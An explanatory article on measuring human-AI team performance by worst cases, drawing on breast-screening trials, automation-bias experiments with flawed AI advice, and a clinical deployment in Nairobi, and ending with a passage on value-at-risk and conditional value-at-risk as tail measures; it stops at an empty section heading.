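# Measuring human-AI team performance by its worst cases rather than its average

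## What counts as a worst case for a person working with an AI?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system offers a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may read an X-ray with a risk score beside it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe this arrangement as common and say people often prefer it because it keeps a human in control. The person and the AI form a human-AI team, and the team's performance is judged by the final decisions. It is usually compared with the unaided baseline, which is the performance of the same people deciding the same kind of cases without the AI.

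Researchers mostly summarise human-AI team performance as an average. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that the most common measure, used in 16 of them, was accuracy (the share of final decisions that are correct). Accuracy measures how often a team goes wrong, but not how much harm its wrong decisions do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) warns that average gains can hide rare, severe failures. Judging a team by its worst cases means examining those failures directly, which first requires some agreement on what "worst" means.

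### A missed cancer and a needless recall

Breast screening is a convenient example, partly because the evidence is unusually good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds stronger evidence that AI benefits clinicians in screening and colonoscopy than in other perceptual tasks. Much of that evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI.

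*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes a trial in which a program scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers saw the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. They recalled the woman for further tests or cleared her. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and before each session a reader rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. The comparison group is close to an ideal unaided baseline, but the trial compares whole procedures (in most cases, one reader with AI against two without) and does not isolate the effect of the AI's advice.

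A reader can make a false negative error, by clearing a woman who has cancer, or a false positive error, by recalling a woman who doesn't. Medical studies therefore tend to report both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test catches, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that in MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Separate figures can show that one kind of error fell while the other rose, which a single figure would hide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), for instance, having the AI withhold some of its advice helped clinicians overall but raised their false negatives.

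In the Swedish trial, accuracy calculated from the published counts was 98.4% both with and without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,110 recalls and 338 detected cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group, which leaves 772 needless recalls. Cancers found between screenings, at 1.55 per 1,000 women, add about 82 misses, for a total of about 854 errors. The group without AI had 765 needless recalls and about 93 misses among 52,872 women. A reader who recalled nobody in the AI group would have had a higher accuracy, about 99.2%, but would have missed all 420 or so cancers.

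The oddity arises because fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, so the score mostly reflects results for healthy women. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin-cancer app that its makers advertise as 99.8% accurate.

Calling every cancer that surfaces between screenings a "miss" can be misleading. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which only 20 to 30% of these cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Many of the others were probably impossible for any reader to detect. They should still be counted, because the purpose is to track bad outcomes regardless of blame.

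### Loss, and the tail of its distribution

The loss of a decision is a number for how bad its outcome is, with zero for no harm and higher numbers for worse outcomes. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) uses a simple version for a human-AI team. A correct final decision has loss 0, a false positive has loss λ₀ and a false negative has loss λ₁. If both λs equal 1, the mean loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the mean loss. Accuracy therefore reflects an average of losses that assumes all errors are equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that in criminal sentencing, this assumption would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

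When λ₀ and λ₁ differ, the errors are asymmetric. Most people would agree that a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, but it is harder to say how much worse. Needless recalls cause anxiety, cost money and may discourage women from coming back, according to van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*. Their study, which involved no AI, followed 21 Dutch radiologists in routine screening and estimated what would happen if each flagged more or fewer women. Ten more flags per 1,000 examinations would find about 0.29 more cancers, and ten fewer would miss about 0.65 more. That is about 33 needless flags for each extra cancer found, but only about 14 needless flags avoided for each extra cancer missed. A programme content with its present threshold is therefore acting roughly as if a missed cancer were between 14 and 33 times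 as bad as a needless recall.

That is a loose inference from one country's practice, and other countries strike a different balance. The Dutch target for recalls is below 2.5%, while two American studies that van der Waal and colleagues cite put the best rate at 7–9% and 12–14%. The gap is partly due to differences in screening intervals and populations, and partly to how many false alarms people will accept to find one more cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues regard any such weight as a value judgement, and note that some people would refuse to weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system at all.

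Once every outcome has a loss, the loss distribution gives the share of cases with each loss. In the AI group in MASAI, 98.4% of cases had no loss, about 1.5% had the loss of a needless recall, and about 0.15% had the loss of a missed cancer. The tail is the small share of cases with the highest losses, here the 82 missed cancers. The mean averages over the whole distribution, while measures such as value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk describe the tail.

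Worst cases also differ in severity, which a single value for "missed cancer" hides. Of the cancers that surfaced between screenings, Gommers and colleagues classed 38 in the AI group and 48 in the other group as stage T2 or higher, meaning broadly a tumour more than two centimetres across. A finer loss scale would assign these a greater loss than a small, slow-growing tumour. Guo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to how people use advice. They measure a bad choice between one's own judgement and the AI's by the payoff lost, because a count of wrong choices would treat trivial and ruinous mistakes alike.

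### Four meanings of "worst"

So far, "worst" has meant single decisions with high losses. Other writers apply the word, or a similar one, to groups of cases, to people, or to repeated runs of the same system. A team can look good under one of these meanings and poor under another.

A worst case can be a group of similar cases on which performance is lowest. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, with no human reader involved. Its overall accuracy was 0.87, but when they used a clustering method to sort the 22,281 test images into 15 groups of similar images, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 between groups. Which group is worst depends on how much each kind of error matters. In the group with accuracy 0.61, the model called nearly every heart enlarged, so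 almost all its errors were false alarms. In another group, accuracy was 0.89, but the model missed nine in ten of the enlarged hearts. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the second group may well be the more dangerous.

The worst case can also be the worst-performing person. A hospital might reasonably worry about its weakest radiologist even if none of that radiologist's individual decisions is catastrophic. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI help. Each radiologist gave a probability for each finding, and the error was its distance from the reference probability on a scale of 0 to 100. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With the AI, the radiologist who gained most improved by 1.4 points and the one who lost most got worse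 by 1.3. Some of that spread is noise, but after a correction for measurement error, the half who benefited least still got worse by 0.36 points on average, while the other half improved by 0.47. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

The last kind of worst case is the worst run of a given task. Many current systems, particularly agents that use a language model to carry out tasks step by step, can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a mean success rate does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random. Suppose that one agent always completes the same half of its tasks, while a second has an even chance on every task. Both average 50%. *On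 the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For three runs, it is 50% for the first agent and 12.5% for the second. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), between 18% and 46% of 50 repeated tasks changed score from one run to another, depending on the model, though the rises and falls cancelled out in the average. These agents worked alone, but in a team the same instability would mean that a person could get good advice on a case one day and bad advice on it the next.

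From here on, a worst case is an individual decision with a high loss. The other meanings are useful mainly for finding such decisions, since an unusual kind of X-ray, a reader whom the AI misleads or an unlucky run can each produce one.

### When the person and the AI are both wrong

A person and an AI adviser are supposed to catch some of each other's mistakes. The cases of most concern are those in which neither catches the other's mistake. Two ideas are easily confused here. An overlapping error is a case that the person and the AI each get wrong when working alone. A joint failure is a case in which the AI's output and the person's final decision are both wrong.

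They come apart because advice changes minds. Raees and Papangelis set out all eight combinations of a person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes it possible to put numbers on them:

accuracy = p·q + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)q·h

Here p is the person's unaided accuracy and q is the AI's. The probability that a person who was right accepts wrong advice is f, and the probability that a person who was wrong accepts right advice is h. The first term covers cases that both get right, the second covers wrong advice that the person rejects, and the third covers right advice that the person accepts. If p is 80%, q is 90%, f is 30% and h is 70%, the team's accuracy is 90.2%. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 100, which divide up as follows.

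| Person's first judgement | Final decision | Overlapping error? | Joint failure? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | No | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | No | Yes | 24 |
| Right | Right | No | No | 56 |

The team has 44 joint failures, of which 20 are overlapping errors and 24 are cases the person would have gotten right without the AI. It makes another 54 errors by rejecting correct advice, for a total of 98. The zero in the second row comes from the simplifying assumption that a person never recovers when both start out wrong. The formula also multiplies the two accuracies as if the person and the AI erred independently, which may not be true of real teams.

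A study's design limits which of these quantities can be counted. Counting overlapping errors requires a judgement that the person makes before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect one. The Swedish radiologists saw the risk score from the start, so there is no record of how they would have judged the same mammograms without it. Joint failures can still be counted if someone decides what makes a score wrong. For example, a cancer that the AI scored 3 and the radiologist cleared would clearly count as a joint failure.

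### Two teams

Two invented teams will serve as a running example. They decide the same kind of cases, and their losses are as follows.

| | Right (loss 0) | Error of loss 1 | Error of loss 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 94% | 6% | none |
| Team B | 96% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

In 10,000 decisions, Team A can expect 600 errors, all minor. Team B can expect 400, of which 390 are minor and ten are each a thousand times worse. Team B's mean accuracy is two percentage points higher.

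## What have averages hidden in studies of people working with AI?

Most published comparisons would rank Team B above Team A, because they compare average performance. This is clearest in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into a single estimate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. To combine experiments that scored performance on different scales, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' mean performance divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the mean). On average, human-AI teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

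The three researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 1,955 results from 420 papers and find much the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people working alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The shortfall is based on only 171 results because few of the experiments tested the AI alone.

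These figures are useful for deciding whether AI help is worth having. They provide little information about bad decisions, because they are averaged twice, first over the decisions within each experiment and then over the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues can compare experiments, and they find that chance explains less than a tenth of the variation between them. For example, teams gained more over unaided people when the AI alone was better than the person alone. But they cannot compare individual decisions, because their analysis has little more than a mean, a standard deviation and a number of participants for each condition in each experiment.

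Even with data on severity, Hedges' g would be a poor way to find a rare disaster. If the two invented teams were scored on accuracy, g would favour Team B by about 0.09. Yet Team B's mean loss is about 1.04, 17 times Team A's 0.06. The ten catastrophes that cause this also raise Team B's standard deviation to about 32, and g divides the difference in means by the teams' pooled standard deviation. For loss, g is therefore only about 0.04 in Team A's favour, which most readers would dismiss as negligible.

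In clinical medicine, studies can also average the wrong outcome. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The quality of documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26–36%. A clinical note can easily be clearer and more complete than the one it replaces and still contain an invented allergy. Wang and colleagues want future trials to use a common set of outcomes that puts safety and errors first.

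### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, ran an experiment that separates cases by how good the AI's output was. The university's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes it as one of the largest of its kind. The three published their paper in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, and they also wrote the AI Frontiers article that warns of averages hiding rare failures.

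The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and judged how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant data such as vital signs, and with both. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

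Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and they did well if they rated emergencies high and everyone else low. Those percentages show the AI's effect relative to how well participants told the two groups apart without it. Suppose that unaided nurses gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% decline would close it, so the ratings would no longer help identify emergencies. A 120% decline would reverse it, and the nurses would worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

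Testing the nurses and the AI separately would not have predicted this. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that neither was better on every case, and that the AI struggled with some patients whom unaided nurses assessed easily. Despite these complementary strengths, a misleading prediction on one of these easy cases led nurses to misjudge a patient they would otherwise have gotten right. In the terms used earlier, these are joint failures without overlapping errors. Annotations shown beside a prediction did little to help, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo attributes this to the prediction's display as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

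The three engineers call their method joint activity testing. People and the AI work together on increasingly difficult cases, chosen so that the AI does well on some, is mediocre on others and fails on the rest. The tester scores these three groups separately because, the engineers argue, a single average would let good results on some cases hide bad results on others. They also want testers to check whether people recognise and recover from AI mistakes, since no set of test cases can include every failure that will occur in a hospital. The method is slow and expensive compared with running an algorithm on stored data, and most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

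If every prediction were either as good as the best in the experiment or as misleading as the worst, the gains and losses would cancel out when somewhere between 31% and 41% of predictions were misleading. With 10% misleading, the average would improve by roughly 40%, even though participants would still do about as badly as chance, or worse, on one patient in ten. This calculation exaggerates the contrast, because most real predictions fall between these extremes, but it illustrates why a large average benefit is weak evidence that people can cope with the AI's failures.

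The percentages may not apply to a hospital ward. Most of the participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, working in a simulation with ten cases. Unlike the participants, a practising nurse can also go and look at the patient.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Several randomised trials have isolated the effect of wrong advice by inserting it on purpose. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for one such trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026). All had completed 20 hours of training in using and checking LLMs. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

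Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Physicians given flawed advice were also less likely to name the right diagnosis as their first choice (76.1% against 90.5%).

The 73.3% average also hides part of the effect, because it covers all six cases and the advice was sound in three of them. If the physicians did as well as the comparison group on those three, the unadjusted fall of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three, where it would be about 23 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of participants in both groups did so. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may therefore have been larger still. The standard deviation of the scores was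 30.5 points with flawed advice and 19.7 without, which hints that most scores held up and some fell sharply.

The trial did not include physicians working without an LLM, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice but not whether it is worse than no advice. The trial's title refers to *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. Without an unaided group, it is hard to tell how many of the errors came from this bias and how many the physicians would have made anyway.

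An earlier mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues has the same gap in its design but covers a wider range of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

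Experience helped, then, but a very experienced reader with a wrong suggestion still did much worse than a novice with a right one. The study also illustrates how far an average can depend on a choice made by the experimenters. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy works out at about 62%. If only 3% had been wrong and the readers had behaved in the same way, it would have been about 78%. Their reaction to a wrong suggestion would be identical in both cases, and just as alarming. (Readers who rarely meet a wrong suggestion may well become more trusting, in which case the second figure is too high.)

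*From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety in medical AI, describes a larger trial with 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Images explaining the AI's reasoning did not significantly protect clinicians from following the biased AI.

### Hiding the doubtful advice

If wrong advice does so much damage, the AI could withhold its least reliable output. Engineers call this selective prediction. They usually evaluate it by simulation, assuming that a person who receives no advice on a case will decide it as if there were no AI.

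*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. They reviewed cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath that can come from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, alone or in combination. For each patient, they decided separately whether to treat each condition. Each clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers identified a group of 28 predictions, out of 135, nearly all of which were wrong. For those 28, half of the clinicians saw the model's prediction, and the rest saw a message that the model was deferring to them.

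The results for treatment decisions on those 28 were as follows.

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (needless treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (missed treatment) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap of seven points was not statistically significant. But the separate error rates show that hiding them removed almost all of the extra needless treatments without reducing the missed ones. Missed treatments stayed about 11 points above the level without AI, a statistically significant increase. The researchers add that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

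It isn't clear why clinicians treated less. They may have taken the lack of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it was not. Or the conditions that did have a prediction may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used an AI tool in their practice and by only 2 points among those who had. The researchers called this comparison exploratory and did not test it for significance, and the clinicians who had used AI were also older and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

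Two features of the design limit how far the results apply outside the study. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which no real system could do. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice could account for some of the change. Neither limitation explains why one kind of error returned to its former level while the other did not.

### Helping most readers and hindering the best

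The idea that an average can conceal opposite effects on different people predates the current generation of AI. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, which places prompts on suspicious areas. The original study had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues looked at whether the effect varied with the reader's skill and the difficulty of the cancer.

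The program's prompts raised sensitivity by 0.016 on 45 relatively easy cancers for the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy tissue. For the six readers who were best at this, prompts lowered sensitivity by 0.145 on 15 difficult cancers. A plausible explanation is that the program often failed to mark the difficult cancers, and a skilled reader who might have found one alone took the lack of a prompt as a sign that no cancer was there.

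The larger effect applies to far fewer readings. The rise of 0.016 means about 32 more detections in 1,980 readings (44 readers × 45 cancers), while the fall of 0.145 means about 13 fewer in 90 readings (6 readers × 15 cancers). On these numbers, the prompts did more good than harm overall, but a hospital that assigned its hardest mammograms to its best readers would have had reason to worry about the prompts.

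The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers drew the boundaries between groups after seeing the data. This matters a great deal because the smaller group had only 90 readings. If readers normally catch about half of such cancers, and the readings are independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.07 between two sets of 90. The observed fall is about twice that. It would be fairly persuasive if someone had predicted it in advance for those six readers and 15 cancers, but it is much less persuasive because the researchers picked them out afterwards. The finding is best treated as a hypothesis that later studies could test with different readers.

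*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, on a similar but more recent null result from a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone beat 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. The AI helped most when its output was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and uncertain output made performance worse.

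An average can also hide good results. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed rare diseases before and after reviewing an AI agent's output. Each gained 10 to 35 percentage points on the more common of these diseases. The researchers also describe the AI as a stabilising influence on the rarest ones, where the specialists were least accurate on their own. The sample is very small, but the study suggests that AI can help without worsening results on the hardest cases.

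### AI Consult: the clinicians at the bad end

The studies discussed so far used test cases, but Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an LLM in routine use across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, which built the tool, AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a clinician fills in the patient's record, AI Consult checks each step and shows a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but need not follow.

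Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated the records of a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The result is still among the better evidence that an LLM can improve ordinary care.

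The physicians counted omissions such as missing patient education as errors, though, alongside wrong medications. The published reductions imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Most of these errors cannot have been disasters, and the drop could have come largely from the milder ones. The physicians also rated the urgency of each visit, and Korom and colleagues found no obvious trend in the tool's effect between more and less urgent visits. That is mildly reassuring, but a visit's urgency doesn't determine how serious an error in it is.

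Korom and colleagues also compared individual clinicians by the share of their visits "left in red", meaning that at least one final check was still red when the visit ended. This is a reasonable indicator of trouble, since physicians found a treatment error 68% of the time when the final treatment check was red, compared with 34% when it was green. At first, the clinicians with the tool left 35–40% of visits in red, about the same as those without it. Penda then began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and the figure fell to 20%.

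The improvement was uneven. At the 10th percentile, where clinicians left fewer visits in red than 90% of their colleagues, the share of visits left in red fell from 20% to zero. It also fell considerably at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. At the 90th percentile, among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, the share rose again towards the end of the coaching period, and the researchers suspect that these clinicians had generally stopped engaging with the tool. Only five or six of the group's 57 clinicians were above the 90th percentile, and they may not have been the same people each week. Still, a manager who saw only the fall to 20% would have missed the clinicians who most needed attention.

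The study recorded only a few of the most serious outcomes. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports in ten weeks, seven from the group with AI Consult and five from the group without. Each group had one death. The patient who died in the group without AI Consult was a young adult with chest pain. The tool was running silently in the background and raised several red alerts about the patient. In the other group, the tool recommended oxygen for an infant who later died. This was early in the rollout, when alerts were not reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

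Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice created a new danger. But in three of the seven reports from the AI group, the clinician made a mistake and the tool failed to suggest anything safer. One of the three involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The 13% reduction in treatment errors doesn't show how common these joint failures are. The reports don't either, because a problem is reported only if someone notices it and decides to file a report. Twelve reports are also far too few to tell whether the tool made serious harm more or less likely.

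### Chance findings and rare conditions

Anyone who divides a dataset in enough ways will find a group that did badly. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 64%. This is a serious problem for the result on Povyakalo and colleagues' six best readers, and for the comparison between clinicians with and without AI experience in the selective-prediction study. It also applies to the worst-performing clinician or radiologist in any study, because whoever comes last is likely to have been unlucky as well as weak. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by correcting for measurement error in their study of 140 radiologists, and some of the differences between radiologists remained after the correction.

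The trials of wrong advice are much less vulnerable to this problem. Qazi and colleagues chose which cases would contain errors before any physician saw them, and the selective-prediction researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Nurses, radiologists and hospital physicians also all did worse with wrong advice, across different tasks and kinds of AI, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

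A second objection is that these findings are correct but may not matter much. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 40 points but occurs in only one case in 100, it lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points, and a gain of one point on the other 99 cases more than makes up for it. On this view, the average already gives the bad condition the right weight, and reporting that condition by itself makes a good tool look frightening.

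The arithmetic is right, but it requires the true frequency of wrong advice, which cannot be learned from these experiments. Qazi and colleagues chose to make the advice wrong in three of six cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in 12 of 40, so that they would have enough wrong advice to study. Averages from such experiments can therefore mislead in either direction about how the AI would perform in practice, and may well make it look worse than it would be. Separate results for right and wrong advice are more useful, because a hospital can combine them with its own estimate of how often its AI is wrong, and revise the answer if a new scanner or a different group of patients makes the AI less reliable.

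The objection also depends on treating all errors as equally bad, as accuracy does. If wrong advice mostly leads clinicians to send home patients who are about to collapse, a small gain elsewhere doesn't make up for it. None of these experiments can show whether this happens, because none assigned a loss to each decision. Researchers have begun to grade errors by potential harm for language models working alone, as in the medical benchmark NOHARM, but the trials of wrong advice counted a fatal misjudgement the same as a harmless one.

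## Which measures summarise the worst outcomes?

If a trial assigned a loss to each decision, the researchers would have thousands of losses to reduce to one or two figures that readers could compare. Banks have faced the same problem for decades, because a bank can fail on one bad day and its average day is a poor guide to that risk. Most measures of bad outcomes therefore come from finance, and the best known are value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Researchers do not appear to have reported CVaR in any trial of people working with AI, but it is easy to calculate from the losses.

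### From the maximum to CVaR

The simplest summary is the maximum loss, which is 1 for Team A and 1,000 for Team B. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls it severely conservative because it depends only on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Team B's maximum would still be 1,000 if its catastrophes came once in a billion decisions instead of once in a thousand. Researchers see only the largest loss in their own sample, which can rise but never fall as they collect more cases. A small trial therefore tends to make a team look safer than a large one would.

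VaR at level α is the smallest value that losses stay at or below in at least a share α of cases. Team B makes no error in 96% of its decisions, so its VaR at 95% is 0, while Team A makes no error in 94%, so its VaR at 95% is 1. At 99%, VaR is 1 for both teams. VaR therefore either favours Team B or rates the teams equally, and Team B's catastrophes don't affect it until α exceeds 99.9%.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR at 95% is the *minimum* loss in the worst 5% of cases, which makes it an odd measure for anyone worried about those cases. They propose instead using CVaR, which they call expected shortfall and which is the *mean* loss over the worst 1 − α share of cases.

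In 10,000 decisions, the worst 1% are 100 decisions. For Team B, these are the ten catastrophes and 90 of the minor errors, so CVaR at 99% is (10 × 1,000 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 100.9. The worst 5% are 500 decisions, made up of the ten catastrophes, all 390 minor errors and 100 correct decisions, which gives 10,390 / 500 = 20.8. Team A's 600 minor errors are more than enough to fill either tail, so its CVaR is 1 at both levels. (A team that made a minor error in every single decision would also score 1, a weakness that matters most when outcomes are simply right or wrong.)

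| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Maximum loss | 1 | 1,000 |
| VaR at 95% | 1 | 0 |
| VaR at 99% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 95% | 1 | 20.8 |
| CVaR at 99% | 1 | 100.9 |

CVaR rises from the mean loss towards the maximum as α increases from zero towards 100%, because the tail it averages shrinks from all cases to only the worst. It also changes smoothly with α, whereas VaR can jump. Moving α from 99.9% to 99.91% raises Team B's VaR from 1 to 1,000 but leaves its CVaR at 1,000.

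The published counts from the Swedish screening trial allow the same calculation for real radiologists. Suppose a needless recall has a loss of 1 and a missed cancer a loss of 20, a ratio within the range that Dutch practice implies. CVaR at 99% is then about 3.9 with AI and 4.3 without, while VaR at 99% is 1 in both groups. The whole gap in CVaR comes from a difference of about 11 missed cancers among more than 100,000 women, so it may well be due to chance.

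VaR has the practical merit that nobody has to decide exactly how bad a catastrophe is. If Team B's catastrophes had a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, its CVaR at 99% would rise to 1,000.9 while its VaR stayed at 1. Anyone who distrusts the numbers people attach to disasters might therefore prefer VaR, but it is an odd choice for judging worst cases because it can stay the same when disasters become ten times worse.

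### Ties at the threshold

The common description of CVaR as the average of the losses beyond VaR is correct when losses vary continuously, as money nearly does. Losses from decisions usually take only a few values, so many cases can have a loss exactly equal to VaR, and the description is then ambiguous.

For Team B at 99%, VaR is 1. Only the catastrophes have a loss strictly above 1, and their average loss is 1,000. Cases with a loss of 1 or more make up 4% of all decisions, and their average loss is 26. The correct figure, 100.9, lies between these two averages. Team A has no losses strictly above its VaR, so the average of such losses doesn't exist.

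Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, solve the problem by including only as many of the tied cases as it takes to fill the tail. They show that the result is a weighted average:

CVaR = w · VaR + (1 − w) · U, where w = (F − α) / (1 − α)

Here U is the mean of the losses strictly above VaR, and F is the share of cases with a loss no greater than VaR. For Team B at 99%, F is 0.999 and w is 0.9, so CVaR is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9.

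CVaR is easy to compute from a dataset. The researcher sorts the losses from worst to best and averages the first 1 − α share of them. If that share is not a whole number of cases, the last case gets partial weight. In a study of 250 decisions, for instance, CVaR at 99% is the average over the worst two and a half cases, with the third-worst given half weight. An average over so few cases is a poor estimate, even if the researcher treats ties carefully.

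A second formula avoids ties altogether. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced a way to calculate VaR and minimise CVaR at the same time, based on the following result:

CVaR = the minimum over c of { c + E[(L − c)+] / (1 − α) }

L is the loss, E is the average over all cases, and (L − c)+ is the amount by which a loss exceeds c, or zero if it does not. For Team B at 99%, c = 0 gives 103.9, c = 1 gives 100.9 and c = 10 gives 109. The minimum is at c = 1, which is Team B's VaR.

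Raising c by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second term by the same amount multiplied by the share of cases with losses above c, divided by 1 − α. The reduction is larger than the addition as long as that share exceeds 1 − α. This stops being true at VaR, so the minimum falls there. Tied cases don't change this result because a loss equal to c has no excess over c.

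The formula is most useful for choosing a policy. A hospital might want to minimise CVaR by choosing the risk score above which a second radiologist should read a mammogram. It can search over that score and c together instead of calculating VaR separately for each policy.

### What coherence means for decisions

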